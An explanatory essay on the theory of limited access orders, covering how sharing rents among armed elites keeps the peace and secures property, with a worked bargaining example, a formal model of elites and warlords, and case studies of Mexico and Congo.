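# Limited access orders and elite bargains as the foundation of property security

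## Violence, rents and property: the basic ideas

The theory of limited access orders tries to explain how societies keep violence in check and how their methods affect property. Its main statement is the 2009 book *Violence and Social Orders*, by the economist Douglass North, the economic historian John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In any society, some people command soldiers, police or armed followers and could use them to take a farm, shop or house from whoever holds it, and the theory addresses why they mostly leave such property alone.

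North and colleagues argue that through most of recorded history, people capable of organised violence held back because fighting would have put their privileges at risk. Property has come to rest on laws that treat owners alike and on armed forces that obey the political system only in the last two centuries, and only in some countries. North and colleagues call their account a conceptual framework, offer no formal model, and say that their historical cases illustrate the ideas without conclusively testing them.

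Suppose a family runs a mill. If it keeps the mill because it has enough armed sons and neighbours to drive off attackers, it has possession, which lasts only as long as its strength does. If a duke granted it the mill and the other lords accept the grant, so that anyone who seizes the mill has to deal with them, the family has a privilege. A privilege can be quite safe and can pass from parent to child, but it depends on who the miller is and on whether the duke still has influence among the lords. The family has a right in the full sense if it holds a deed that a court would enforce on the same terms for a duke's cousin or for a newcomer whom nobody in the district knows. The mill may look equally secure from day to day in all three cases, but if the duke falls from favour, his grant no longer reliably protects the family, whereas a deed still would.

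A government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Wallis (2011), in *Politics, Economics, and Violence*, calls this the Weingast paradox. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets need political institutions that limit the state's ability to confiscate wealth, and he gave federalism much of the credit for such limits in England and the United States. Wallis adds that the usual version of the paradox assumes that the government means to enforce the same rules for everyone. A government might be able to keep its promises to some groups but not to all.

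### Rents, elites and organisations

A rent, in the economic sense used here, is income from an asset or activity above what it would earn in its next best use. *Violence and Social Orders* gives the example of a worker who would take a job at $10 an hour but not at $9.99. If her employer pays her $15, she earns a rent of $5 an hour. Rents are hard to measure because an outsider can see the $15 but has to guess the $10. They matter here because a person who earns one has something to lose. At $15 an hour the worker is better off than she would be elsewhere, so she has a reason to care whether the firm survives. Likewise, a lord with the only licence to trade salt in his province has a reason to care whether the regime that issued it survives.

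An elite, in this theory, is a person or group whose support or opposition can decide whether a political order survives. Generals are an obvious example, but people can also gain this influence through faith, money, office or organisation. In the earliest states, priests and politicians gathered and distributed the harvest, and no warrior could have lived off his rents without them. An elite bargain is an understanding, written or not, in which elites divide power and rents and refrain from fighting. The dominant coalition is the set of elites whose bargain governs the society.

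North long described institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the teams. Institutions include written laws, informal norms, shared beliefs and the means of enforcement. A speed limit of sixty miles an hour is an institution, and a driver learns from it both how fast she may go and how fast to expect everyone else to go. The expectation matters as much as the prohibition, because people are far more willing to obey a rule, especially a rule against violence, when they believe that others will obey it too. The same rule can therefore have different effects in different places. Elections with open political competition give citizens some control over officials, but North and colleagues hold that elections without such competition often fail to do so.

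An organisation is a specific group of people who pursue a mix of common and individual goals by partly coordinating what they do. An adherent organisation holds together only while every member finds it worthwhile to stay. A contractual organisation can also call on an outsider, such as a court, to enforce its members' agreements. Its members can therefore promise each other things that they might later prefer not to do, which makes it far more useful for trade or manufacture. Whoever decides which groups may use the courts in this way controls something valuable, and "access" in the theory means, above all, access to contractual organisations.

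### Personal and impersonal rights

A personal right belongs to someone because of who he is or whom he knows. The standard example is the nobility of medieval Europe. Nobles formed a class with grades, but most held their own particular set of privileges, so one duke could do things that no other duke could. An impersonal right is one that everyone in a general category holds on the same terms, though the category need not include the whole population. A rule that treats all landowners alike is impersonal among landowners, even if most people own no land.

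Wallis (2011), in *Institutions, organizations, impersonality, and interests*, distinguishes anonymous dealings from impersonal ones. Medieval European merchants dealt anonymously when they traded across borders with people they had never met, because each knew which community the other came from and relied on that community to constrain him. Treatment is impersonal only if the same rule applies to everyone and the people who enforce it are unbiased. An honest judge who applies one law to nobles and another to peasants does not treat people impersonally, and neither does a corrupt judge with a single law for all. Wallis (2014), in *Leviathan Denied*, uses the name "identity rules" for rules whose form or enforcement depends on the social identity of the people they cover, and he holds that most societies, past and present, have lived under them.

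Wallis illustrates the difference with two disputed elections. In the American presidential election of 2000, the Supreme Court ruled for George W. Bush, and Al Gore and the Democratic Party accepted the ruling although they lost a great deal by doing so. In Kenya, after the close election of December 2007, the losing side rejected the result and hundreds of people died in two months of violence. The fighting ended when the factions agreed to change the rules to suit particular people, creating the office of prime minister for the defeated candidate, Raila Odinga, and adding cabinet posts for both camps. Two elections chosen for their contrast cannot explain why politicians put the rules ahead of their organisations in one country and not in the other, but they show clearly what Wallis wants to explain.

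North and colleagues go further, claiming that limited access orders cannot issue even a driving licence on impersonal terms. Their evidence is a study of corruption in India, which is limited support for a claim about some 175 countries.

Every form of secure property, even the miller's deed, depends on a promise by people who could break it. The promise is a credible commitment when others believe it because keeping it benefits those who made it. Suppose a patron offers a farmer protection in return for part of each harvest. The farmer can believe the patron if the patron's share of future harvests is worth more to him than what he spends on protection, and the patron can believe the farmer if protection is worth more to the farmer than the grain he gives up. Neither has to be honest, but both must expect to keep dealing with each other. A patron who thinks he will lose his position next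 month has every reason to take the whole harvest now. The commitment is stronger if the patron's standing among other powerful men depends on keeping his followers, because breaking his promise could then lose him that standing as well as future grain. Economists reason in the same way about governments. *Time Consistency*, a primer on economic policy from Money and Banking, argues that a policy promise is credible only where institutions make later policymakers worse off if they break it.

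### Three social orders

North and colleagues define a social order as a way of organising society that deals with violence and determines who may form organisations. They identify three in human history.

In the foraging order, hunter-gatherers live in groups of perhaps 25 to 50. They control violence through personal knowledge. Everyone knows who has a temper and who keeps his word, and everyone expects to meet again. These groups are often fiercely egalitarian, and the best hunter eats no more than the others. Personal knowledge stops working in larger groups because nobody can know a thousand people well enough to judge how dangerous each one is. Estimates of the largest group that can live this way run to about 150, and permanent groups of more than several hundred people appeared only about ten thousand years ago.

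The limited access order emerged with those larger groups, between five and ten thousand years ago. Its elites reserve land, trade, worship, education and the right to form organisations for themselves, and the rents from these privileges hold the dominant coalition together. It is also called the natural state, because for most of the last ten thousand years it was almost the only kind of large society that could keep order. The category is very broad, including Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE, Tudor England and Russia under Putin. Ordinary people in such societies have some protection for themselves and their goods, but they get it through a patron, as a duke's dependants or as members of a particular ethnic group or network. Outsiders can enter the elite, as some Roman slaves did, but those slaves also needed a patron.

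In an open access order, anyone who meets general criteria may form economic and political organisations, and the political system controls the army and the police. People seek rents there as much as anywhere else, but a large profit or a political favour attracts competitors, who are free to set up a firm or a party and compete the advantage away. Because these privileges erode quickly, a government cannot easily use them to secure lasting loyalty, and if it abuses its control of force, organised opponents can remove it from office. The first open access orders emerged in the early nineteenth century. In 2009 North and colleagues estimated that about 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's population, were open access orders and the other 175 were limited access orders.

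As evidence for this division, they sorted 184 countries by income per head in 2000 and looked at growth in each year from 1950 to 2004. In good years, countries below $20,000 grew faster than the rich ones, at 5.35 percent against 3.88 percent (the rich group leaves out four oil producers). But the poorer countries had good years only 66 percent of the time, against 84 percent, and in bad years their incomes fell by an average of 4.88 percent, against 2.33 percent. On these figures, the poorer countries' problem was that their economies shrank too often and too far. Trade and business associations are also more common in richer countries, with about 3 per million people in the poorest and 64 per million in the richest. However, these comparisons sort countries by income, which is only a rough stand-in for access. Singapore, for example, was the seventh-richest country on their list but ranked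 109th on their measure of democracy. They believe open access is what makes rich countries steady, and the tables are consistent with this but do not establish it.

### Why the theory starts from a coalition

Most theories of the state begin with a ruler. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and later writers found it convenient to treat the holder of that monopoly as one person with one set of interests, because a single ruler's incentives are easy to work out. In 1981 North himself modelled the state as a monarch who maximises his revenue. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, whereas one who settles down takes a regular share and so gains from letting his victims prosper. On this view, property is fairly safe whenever the ruler is greedy and patient.

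North and colleagues object that the single-ruler model assumes a monopoly on force without explaining how anyone came to have one, which is the hard part. No king is stronger than all of his peers together. He is powerful because he heads a coalition that can beat its rivals, and he stays king only while he can keep it together. The model also leaves out what the coalition's members want from each other, so it gives the wrong explanation for the privileges they hand out. It makes a trading monopoly look like simple greed, when the monopoly may be what keeps a general loyal. In many countries, much of the power to coerce also lies outside the formal government. North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), in *Limited access orders in the developing world*, write that the state in a limited access order has no secure monopoly on violence.

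Wallis therefore begins with people who are about equally dangerous. Suppose two men from separate groups, neither able to dominate his own, agree to come to each other's aid. Each can now dominate his group because he can call on help from outside it. (Wallis admits that two is a simplification, since two men cannot guard each other while they sleep.) Their power comes from the alliance rather than from physical strength or weapons, and the alliance lasts because both would lose income if they fought. When one of the men makes a promise to his own followers, the other can help to enforce it as an outsider, which a lone ruler cannot offer. Wallis's answer to the question of who guards the guardians is that they guard one another, and he concludes that credible third-party enforcement needs at least two organisations.

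This seems a clearly better account of where states come from than one that starts with a king. It is a weaker objection to single-ruler models of modern rich countries, where North and colleagues accept that the state has a monopoly on legitimate force. It also assumes that nobody can overpower everyone else without allies, who then have to be kept content. Artificial intelligence puts that assumption in question, because one faction might come to control machines that do the work of soldiers, police and officials. It is unclear whether such a faction would still have a reason to leave other people's property alone.

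## How sharing rents keeps armed elites at peace

North and colleagues begin with a world without governments, where everyone must be ready to defend what they have. Some people specialise in violence and protect a small group of clients, but they have more to fear from each other than from anyone else. The account is deliberately stylised, because too little evidence survives to show how the first states formed.

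Two such specialists, A and B, may both want to stop fighting, but they cannot agree to disarm because whoever puts down his weapons first may be killed by the other. In the book's account, they instead divide the land, the people who work it and the trade that passes through it, and each recognises the other's control of his part. Both keep their weapons, but each now lives off his own farmers, who grow more when nobody raids them, so a war would cut his income. If the loss would be large and obvious to both, each can believe that the other will hold back. As with the patron and the farmer, both expect to keep dealing with each other, and years of income are worth more to each than one successful raid.

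The rent from peace is the difference between what a man's assets earn when he does not fight and what they earn when he does. *Defining the State* (Wallis and North 2010), a working outline that followed the book, stresses that only rents of this kind keep the peace. A hoard of silver that would survive a war undamaged gives its owner's neighbour no reason to hold back and may give him a reason to attack. Even a monopoly that makes the whole society poorer can keep two armed men at peace if both would lose by fighting.

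### A numerical example

Suppose the lands of A and B together yield 100 a year in peacetime, and a fight would permanently reduce this by 30 a year. Ten of the 30 is lost to damage, such as burnt barns and slaughtered oxen, and the other 20 is lost because the loser's people and organisations stop producing. The winner takes the remaining 70 and the loser gets nothing.

Let p be A's chance of winning. By fighting, A would get 70p a year on average and B would get 70(1 − p), so neither will accept less than that in peace. If they are equally strong, p is 0.5, and any division of the peacetime income of 100 that gives each at least 35 will keep the peace. An even split gives each 50, including a rent from peace of 15.

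Now suppose that A is much stronger and would win 95 times out of 100. He could expect 66.5 from a war and B only 3.5, so A would reject an even split, which gives him 50. But both men still prefer peace if A gets between 66.5 and 96.5 and B gets the rest. This bargaining range is always 30 wide in this example, because peace yields 100 and the two men's minimum claims add up to 70 whatever the odds of winning. A change in strength therefore moves the shares but need not end the peace.

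The reasoning comes from the bargaining theory of war. The political scientist James Fearon gave its best-known statement in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, where he asked why states ever fight when war destroys things they could have divided. In his model, too, the range of acceptable settlements is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Some deal is always better for both sides than war, so an explanation of war has to show what keeps them from finding that deal or sticking to it. Fearon pointed to leaders who know more about their own strength than their rivals do and have reason to misrepresent it, and to promises that one side will later want to break.

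The example also shows why neither man disarms. If B gave up his weapons, A would be almost certain to win and would fight unless he got nearly 70.

The example assumes that both men know how strong they are. If each believed that he would win three times out of four, each would demand 52.5, and their demands would total 105, more than peace yields. North and colleagues likewise expect violence when groups misjudge each other's capabilities, and they cite Biafra's war with the rest of Nigeria and Bangladesh's with the rest of Pakistan. The two men would also demand too much if they judged their strengths correctly but whoever struck first would win three times out of four. The example also assumes that strength does not change suddenly. A man who expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now. Finally, it assumes that A and B can divide the income in any proportion and that each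 cares only about his average income. That last assumption probably understates the chances of peace, because a cautious man would accept less than 35 to avoid the risk of losing everything.

### Priests, merchants and the right to organise

Because soldiers need others to collect and distribute their rents, the coalition also includes elites who do not fight. Each of them controls or has privileged access to an important activity, such as worship, justice, trade or education. These privileges are valuable because the regime keeps competitors out. In the Aztec Empire, guilds of merchants called *pochteca* had the exclusive right to trade in luxury goods and over long distances. These merchants commanded no army, but they would have lost their living if the regime fell, so they had good reason to help pay for it.

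North and colleagues count the right to form an organisation that the coalition will support among the most valuable of these privileges. Wallis and North attribute its value to A and B acting as outside enforcers for each other. If B enforces A's promise to pay his steward a tenth of the harvest, A can run a larger and more complicated estate than personal loyalty would allow, and A can do the same for B's promises to his followers. If they go to war, both lose their outside enforcer and their organisations become less productive. A and B therefore keep the peace to protect the rents from these organisations.

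In the numerical example, this kind of loss makes up 20 of the 30. Without it, fighting would destroy only 10, leaving 90 for the winner. Two equally strong men would then each need 45, and only divisions between 45–55 and 55–45 would keep the peace. On this account, elites who run productive organisations have much more room for compromise than elites who only collect grain.

Wallis and North also argue that rents make people's behaviour more predictable, because someone who earns far more than his next best alternative does not react to small changes. With the even split, A's chance of winning could rise from 50 percent to about 71 percent before he would do better by fighting. This margin shrinks if trade collapses and peace yields only 80 a year, while a winner could still take 70. Each man now gets 40 from peace and would expect 35 from fighting at even odds, so A would do better by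 fighting once his chance of winning passed about 57 percent. A fall in income therefore makes people in a limited access order both poorer and less predictable.

### The double balance

North and colleagues use the term "double balance" for the match between the distribution of economic privileges and the distribution of political power and the capacity for violence. If elite A would win a fight 95 times out of 100 but receives only half the income, its power and privileges are out of balance, and peace is at risk until A gets more income or becomes weaker.

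Small corrections to members' shares are often hard to make. In the example, A and B can shift income one coin at a time, but real privileges come with titles and offices, such as bishoprics, that are hard to divide. Members who think their share is too small for their power press for more, and may fight if they do not get it. The book therefore describes limited access orders as societies that continue to run on privilege while their dominant coalitions keep dropping members who have become weak and admitting outsiders who have become strong.

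The size of the coalition is also a compromise. A new member adds strength against rivals, but unless he also brings new income, the others have to share their rents with him. If the coalition grows too much, membership is worth little, and members have less to lose by leaving. Trade involves a similar compromise. Specialisation increases the income elites can take a share of, but it usually means letting more people into an activity, and the competition then reduces rents. North and colleagues think this is why limited access orders have repeatedly opened and closed trade without any steady trend.

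Evidence from skeletons fits the claim that larger societies found ways to restrain violence. Wallis and the economist Richard Steckel examined remains from the Americas for injuries inflicted by other people, and found significantly higher rates in small foraging groups than in larger societies. This does not show that rents restrained the violence, because a society under a single dominant ruler might leave the same pattern of injuries.

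### Fragile, basic and mature orders

Limited access orders differ widely in how well they maintain this balance. North and colleagues sort them into three types by the organisations they can support, and treat the types as points on a continuum.

In a fragile order, the state can barely sustain itself. Commitments within the coalition are personal and change quickly, and a bad harvest or a hostile neighbour can break them. The early medieval Germanic kingdoms were fragile orders, and their written laws consisted largely of lists of payments for injuries. Under the Salic code of the Franks, stealing a castrated pig cost 15 solidi, as did cutting off another man's middle finger, and killing a count cost 600. Such payments could settle a feud by giving the victim's family an alternative to revenge. But these societies could not sustain complicated rules about organisations, because the elites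 could not be confident the coalition would last long enough to enforce them. Among countries of their own time, North and colleagues listed Haiti, Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia as fragile.

A basic order has a durable state, with settled ways of choosing the next ruler, fixing tribute and dividing the spoils of conquest, all of which elites might otherwise fight over. Its lasting organisations all belong to the state or are closely tied to it. The Aztec Empire began in 1428, when an alliance of the cities of Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tacuba defeated the Tepanecs, who had dominated the Valley of Mexico. The victors distributed conquered land to leading warriors and nobles. A Council of Four, drawn from the imperial family, held executive power and settled the succession. Anyone who wanted high office had to attend an elite school that taught war, ritual and the reading of sacred books. The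 temples, schools, merchant guilds and army were all parts of one political structure, so nobody could build a serious organisation outside it.

In a mature order, elites can have organisations outside the state, and these normally survive changes in the coalition. The book's example is Lille, in northern France, whose leading citizens held the town's ancient privileges as a corporation. Louis XIV conquered Lille in 1667 and confirmed the privileges in a treaty. Louis XV confirmed them again in 1726 after the town paid him 703,300 livres, though the townspeople regarded the charge itself as a breach of those privileges. Lille could borrow more cheaply than the king, which suggests that lenders trusted the town more than the crown. When the king needed money, he created new municipal offices and made the town borrow to buy them. The corporation was real and long-lasting, but the king kept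 his promises to it only while his finances allowed.

A society will not necessarily move from a fragile to a mature limited access order. The Roman Republic restrained its generals for centuries by limiting consuls to a single year in office and relying on the Senate to discipline any who overstepped. This stopped working when commanders had armies that the Senate could not match. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BCE and Julius Caesar in 49 BCE, and after a long period of civil war Augustus ruled as emperor. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany moved from a mature to a basic order as it forced independent organisations under state control.

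### Why anyone joins the coalition

So far the argument has assumed that people who can raise armed followers want to be in the coalition. The book treats warlords, who stay outside and seize what they can, mainly as a sign that a coalition is breaking down. But some armed groups operate outside the dominant coalition for decades, as Colombia's guerrillas did. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) presents a formal model in which joining is a choice, and examines when those who join are better off.

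The model has a fixed number of violence specialists, each able to raise a small army, and a population of producers who can neither fight nor defend themselves. The specialists are identical. The action has three steps:

1. Each specialist joins the elite or becomes a warlord. If there are *e* elite members and *w* warlords, the elite controls a share of output equal to θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + wᵐ). The number θ, which is at least 1, measures how much better the elite fights because its members cooperate. The number m, between 0 and 1, measures how much sheer numbers matter.
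2. The elite sets a tax on the output that it controls. Warlords take everything they control, because they do not expect to hold their ground for long and no single warlord's looting noticeably affects total production.
3. Producers decide how hard to work. The number α, also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to their effort.

The solution starts from the last step. Producers work less when they expect to lose more, whoever takes it. The elite knows this and sets the tax that raises the most revenue, which is 1 − α. Where output responds strongly to effort, heavy taxes would discourage a lot of production, so the elite taxes lightly. Specialists then switch between the two occupations until both pay the same, which happens when e/w = ((1 − α)θ)^(1/(1 − m)).

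The table works these formulas out for 50 specialists, with θ at 2 and m at 0.5.

| Response of output to effort (α) | Elite's tax rate | Elite members out of 50 | Share of output the elite controls | Share of output producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 35 | 75% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 35% | 16 | 58% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 2 | 29% | 26% |

In the top row, the elite keeps plenty of order but takes three quarters of what its subjects produce. In the bottom row, the elite taxes so lightly that hardly anyone wants to join it, and warlords strip most of the country. Producers keep the most in the middle row. Better cooperation among the elite eases this tradeoff between order and light taxation. If θ rises from 2 to 4 in the middle row, the elite grows to 33 members and controls 85 percent of output, and producers keep 55 percent.

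The book's account relies on rents to keep elite members loyal, but a member who earns only what he would as a warlord gets no rent. The rent returns if members can keep other people out. Van Besouw and colleagues find that when numbers matter little (m = 0.3, α = 0.65), existing members would gain from a smaller coalition. By their payoff formula, an elite of five that shut everyone else out would earn about twice as much per member as the elite that forms when entry is free, which supports the claim that limiting access creates the rents. When numbers matter more (m = 0.7), members would like a larger coalition, but warlords do well enough outside that they do not want to join, so a rule against entry changes nothing.

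In an extension of the model, elite members spend resources fighting each other over the tax revenue. This prospect makes joining the elite less attractive, so it shrinks.

The trade-off between order and light taxes depends heavily on the assumption that warlords take everything. A warlord who expected to hold his valley for twenty years would have the same reason as the elite to leave his farmers something, and presumably some warlords do. The model also covers only one period and leaves out movement of producers and rival coalitions. Fighting does harm only by discouraging producers, so the model has little bearing on whether A and B would go to war when one of them grows stronger. It does show that armed outsiders may be a normal feature of a limited access order, which the book does not allow for.

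In *Understanding the economics of limited access orders* (2016), van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw also question who can organise. Craftsmen, traders and peasants in western Europe, they point out, founded thousands of guilds, town communities and village communities from the eleventh century onwards. Many settled their members' disputes in their own courts without help from the state, and they were most independent in Italy and the Low Countries between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries. Using eighteenth-century Lille as the example therefore makes towns look more dependent on kings than they had been earlier.

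Van Bavel and colleagues add such organisations to the model as a share of output that neither the elite nor warlords can reach. Production and producers' welfare rise faster and faster as this share grows. The violence specialists' income rises at first, because protected producers work harder and so produce more to take, then falls once too much is out of reach. This might explain why lords tolerated guilds and free towns for as long as they did.

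Some of these organisations could also fight. In 1302, at the Battle of the Golden Spurs, militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages beat the French king's army and its 2,500 knights. North and colleagues could reply that a guild able to defeat a king counts as an elite by their own definition. That seems fair, but it makes their claim that elites control organisations less informative, because any group organised well enough to matter would then count as an elite.

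### What property is in such an order

A and B respect each other's holdings because a war would leave both worse off. Each therefore respects only the share that the other's strength and usefulness can support at the time, and this share can change without a war. If they start with an even split and A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 95 percent, B has to give up at least 16.5 of his 50 a year to keep the peace. Estates, tolls and monopolies would pass from B to A without a fight. A limited access order can thus be quite peaceful and still offer its elites little lasting security of property.

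People below the elite depend on the bargain between armed elites indirectly, through their patrons. North and colleagues note that a patron's ability to protect his clients depends partly on how much harm those clients can do to other patrons' clients. A miller who holds his mill by a duke's grant could lose his protection because the duke had to hand the district to a rival.

Property in a limited access order is a privilege that lasts while its holder, or his patron, matters to the coalition. It can last for generations if the family keeps supplying soldiers, revenue or religious authority that the other members value. Elites often want to turn their privileges into rights. But the coalition has an ongoing reason to turn rights back into privileges, because it may need to offer estates or monopolies to a new rival who becomes too strong to ignore. Otherwise, he might prefer to fight.

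## Creating rents to buy peace, and reforms that remove them

If an armed man would lose his monopoly by fighting, a reform that abolishes the monopoly may also remove his reason to keep the peace. North and colleagues drew this lesson for aid donors in a 2007 World Bank paper with the Bank's economist Steven Webb. Donors commonly advised poor countries to copy the institutions of rich ones, such as open markets, independent courts and competitive elections. North and colleagues objected that this advice overlooked how monopolies, licences and patronage restrained violence.

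North and colleagues expected such reforms to go wrong in two ways. Some would open markets and wipe out the rents that held the coalition together. Others would change little, because elites would use the new institution for old purposes. Webb and two co-authors found in 1992, for example, that laws making the central bank independent helped to explain low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. The 2007 paper attributes this to a lack of private organisations strong enough to defend the bank. North and colleagues add that many people exploited by monopolies will not push for reform either, because they fear disorder more than exploitation.

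These two expectations are hard to reconcile, because if elites can usually hollow out a reform, few reforms will get far enough to endanger the peace. North and colleagues give no rule for telling which outcome to expect. They propose no concrete policies, but they treat raising income from about $400 a head to $8,000 as a different problem from raising it from $8,000 to $35,000. In a country torn by violence, they recommend first building a state that can keep armed factions at peace, with democracy and open markets as a long-term goal.

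In the previous section's example, the lands of A and B yield 100 a year in peace and 70 to the winner of a war, so the two equally strong men each need at least 35 to stay peaceful. Suppose a reform lets competitors into their markets, and their joint income falls to 60 because customers and new traders get the rest. If the winner of a war could restore the old monopolies and collect 70, each man would still expect 35 from fighting, and no division of 60 would satisfy both. But if the winner could not restore them and fighting destroyed the same 30 percent as before, he would collect only 42. Each man would then expect 21 from a war and get 30 from an even split, so the peace would hold. On this reasoning, reform threatens peace most where the winner of a war could undo it.

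The government could try to compensate A and B, since competition may well raise total output above 100. But once they have given up their monopolies, they can rely only on the government's promise to keep paying.

### Which rents keep the peace

Many privileges do not help keep the peace. A president's nephew with a monopoly on cement may cost the country as much as a general with the same monopoly, but if the nephew could not raise an armed force, taking it away from him is unlikely to start a war. Whether a rent helps keep the peace therefore depends on whether its holder, or someone who depends on him, could cause serious violence.

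She should also ask whether he would lose the income by fighting. A port or a railway earns little in a war, so its owner has a stake in peace. An armed group can often go on digging gold from a riverbed while it fights, and may have started fighting to get the riverbed. The 2007 paper mentions rulers of Equatorial Guinea and Congo who could sell oil and minerals and have the profits sent to personal accounts in America or Europe. North and colleagues think such income gives elites more reason to preserve the current system. That seems right for future payments, but money already abroad would survive a war, so the fear of losing it gives its owner no reason to keep the peace.

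The history of a privilege can also help show whether its rents keep order. They probably do if members of the coalition have lost their licences after plotting against it and factions have gained larger shares as they grew stronger. They probably do not if the same family has held the same monopoly while its political weight rose and fell. It is important to check this before a reform, because afterwards it is too easy to say that the rents kept the peace if it held, and that they were too small if it did not.

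### Mexico under its ruling party

*In the Shadow of Violence* (2012), edited by North, Wallis, Webb and Weingast, applies the theory to nine developing countries, including Bangladesh and Zambia. Its chapter on Mexico grew out of a conference paper by the political scientist Alberto Díaz-Cayeros. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000. This peace was long by the region's standards, and it followed a revolution in which generals had repeatedly fought each other for the presidency.

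The party spread rents widely. *Entrenched Insiders* (Diaz-Cayeros 2011) describes regulations that secured the dominance of a small number of organisations, including monopolistic firms and unions, and oil income that shielded the ruling coalition from pressure by the rest of society. Peasants received land, but until 1992 most of them could not legally sell or mortgage it, and Diaz-Cayeros judges that land reform failed to build up assets among the poor. Officials also made water, electricity and rubbish collection depend on support for the incumbents, a mechanism that Diaz-Cayeros, the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni and Weingast call "tragic brilliance". Many citizens who preferred the opposition voted for the ruling party to keep their services.

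Mexico opened its trade, sold state companies and removed many regulations near the end of the twentieth century. The legal economy stayed peaceful, but Diaz-Cayeros calls its performance since then "mediocre at best". In his view, Mexico already has rule of law for elites, lasting organisations and consolidated control of the military, but entrenched insiders prevent it from opening further. Consistent with this view, North and colleagues cite the sale of the telephone company as a case where a new technology created rents for new coalition members without taking anything from existing ones.

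In the early 1990s, four large trafficking organisations, based in Tijuana, Juárez, Sinaloa and on the Gulf coast, dominated Mexico's drug trade. Corrupt officials in a centralised one-party system sold them protection, and there was comparatively little violence between them. As the PRI lost its hold on power, the organisations began to fight over territory, and the far greater violence after 2007 fell largely on municipalities that had already seen such turf wars. A Spanish-language paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes part of Mexico's disorder to a transition from one kind of social order to another, and attributes that transition largely to democracy.

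Mexico offers some of the better evidence for the theory because its legal businesses and drug traffickers fared differently. Insiders in legal business kept much of their income through the reforms and had no reason to fight, whereas traffickers lost a protector who could keep them within their territories. However, electoral competition, rather than free trade, removed that protector by ending one-party rule. President Felipe Calderón also sent the army against the traffickers from December 2006, so the end of one-party rule cannot account for all the killing that followed.

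### Congo under Mobutu and after

The Democratic Republic of Congo became independent from Belgium in 1960 and almost immediately faced attempts at secession. Joseph-Désiré Mobutu took the presidency in 1965 and temporarily stabilised the country, according to *Fragile States, Elites, and Rents in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC)* (2012). He relied heavily on income from copper and other minerals to govern. Hesselbein's *The Rise and Decline of the Congolese State* describes about nine years in which Mobutu built up the state and bought off or crushed his rivals, followed by a long breakdown. In 1973 he seized foreign-owned farms, shops and firms and gave many of them to politicians and officials, who often did not know how to run them.

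Mobutu's clients became powerful in their own right, and he had less and less to pay them with. He left army units to live off the population, so soldiers became a source of the violence they were supposed to control. *A Criminal State* (2016), a report by the advocacy group Enough Project, argues that patronage itself caused gross inefficiency and that his strategy of divide and rule created growing opposition. When the patronage money ran low, elites and the population turned against him. He then supported the former Rwandan army and militias that had committed the 1994 genocide and fled across the border. Rwanda and Uganda invaded, the rebel leader Laurent Kabila took the capital in May 1997, and a second war, which began in 1998, drew in about half a dozen African countries.

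Mobutu's fall fits the claim that a coalition lasts only as long as its rents do. It gives much weaker support to the warning about reform, since no donor dismantled his patronage. The payments helped to ruin the economy that financed them, which suggests that a coalition can exhaust the rents it uses to buy peace even without reform. Foreign armies decided when the regime fell.

Foreign investors came into Congolese mining after the wars, but this seems to have redirected rents more than it removed them. The Panama Papers, documents about offshore companies leaked in April 2016, included information about investments in Congolese mines. Laurent's son and successor, Joseph Kabila, was then trying to delay the election due that November. LSE's *Violence and Fragmentation in Congo's Political Marketplace* (2021) describes more than thirty years of conflict in the east, where armed groups have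 kept splitting and violence has become a larger part of politics. It compares Congolese elites to firms competing in a market, with the networks around Kabila and his successor Félix Tshisekedi as the main national rivals. In such a market, a commander can use violence to show what his loyalty is worth. Giving rents to the commanders who currently pose the greatest threat may therefore encourage others to turn to violence.

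### The violence trap

If rents keep the peace but also hold the economy back, a country may be unable to grow out of its need for them. Cox, North and Weingast (2019), in *The Violence Trap*, argue that developing countries are usually in this position. According to the summary of a seminar Weingast gave at King's College London, the limits on entry that create rents for dangerous people also hinder the growth of a complex economy. Yet such an economy would make fighting unattractive, because civil conflict would badly disrupt it and its profits would be hard to confiscate.

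A warlord can capture a copper mine and have it working again within months. He would gain much less from an engineering firm whose designers had fled and whose foreign customers had found another supplier. In the numerical example, a complex economy increases the loss from war and so widens the bargaining range.

Cox and colleagues conclude that a country can usually open access and restrain its rulers only after its economy has become specialised enough, but that its economy can usually become that specialised only after those reforms. A lord in medieval Europe who spent his money on barns instead of knights would have had the same difficulty, because he would have become richer and easier to rob.

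Their data measure how often governments fall by force. In a passage that the blogger Bill Pratt quotes, they put the median time between violent changes of regime at 7 years in the poorest half of the world's countries, 12.5 years in the richest developing countries and 60 years in the richest tenth of all countries. If the risk were the same every year, the annual chance of a violent change would be roughly 9, 5 and 1 percent, respectively.

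The large jump between the richest developing countries and the richest tenth suggests that moderate prosperity brings only modest protection, as the trap implies. But the figures cannot show which way the causation runs. Countries that happen to avoid coups have more time to become rich, and poverty may cause coups for reasons unrelated to restricted entry. The trap also makes it harder to explain how today's rich countries, which were once poor and violent, escaped it.

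### Do liberalising reforms lead to civil war?

In *Lessons*, the closing chapter of their 2012 book, North, Wallis and colleagues write that reforms that insert open access institutions into limited access orders often fail and "sometimes exacerbate the problem of violence". The book's nine country studies cannot show how often this happens. The closest thing to a statistical test concerns the structural adjustment programmes of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies. These programmes have typically required governments to cut spending, free prices and open their markets.

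*Economic Liberalization via IMF Structural Adjustment* (Hartzell, Hoddie and Bauer, 2010) found that entering an IMF structural adjustment programme was associated with a higher risk of civil war breaking out, after trying to correct for the fact that programmes do not go to countries at random. Earlier researchers had compared countries by how open their economies were. Hartzell and colleagues argued that a high level of openness need not cause conflict, but that the process of opening creates new winners and losers, and a weak government in a financial crisis has trouble coping with the losers.

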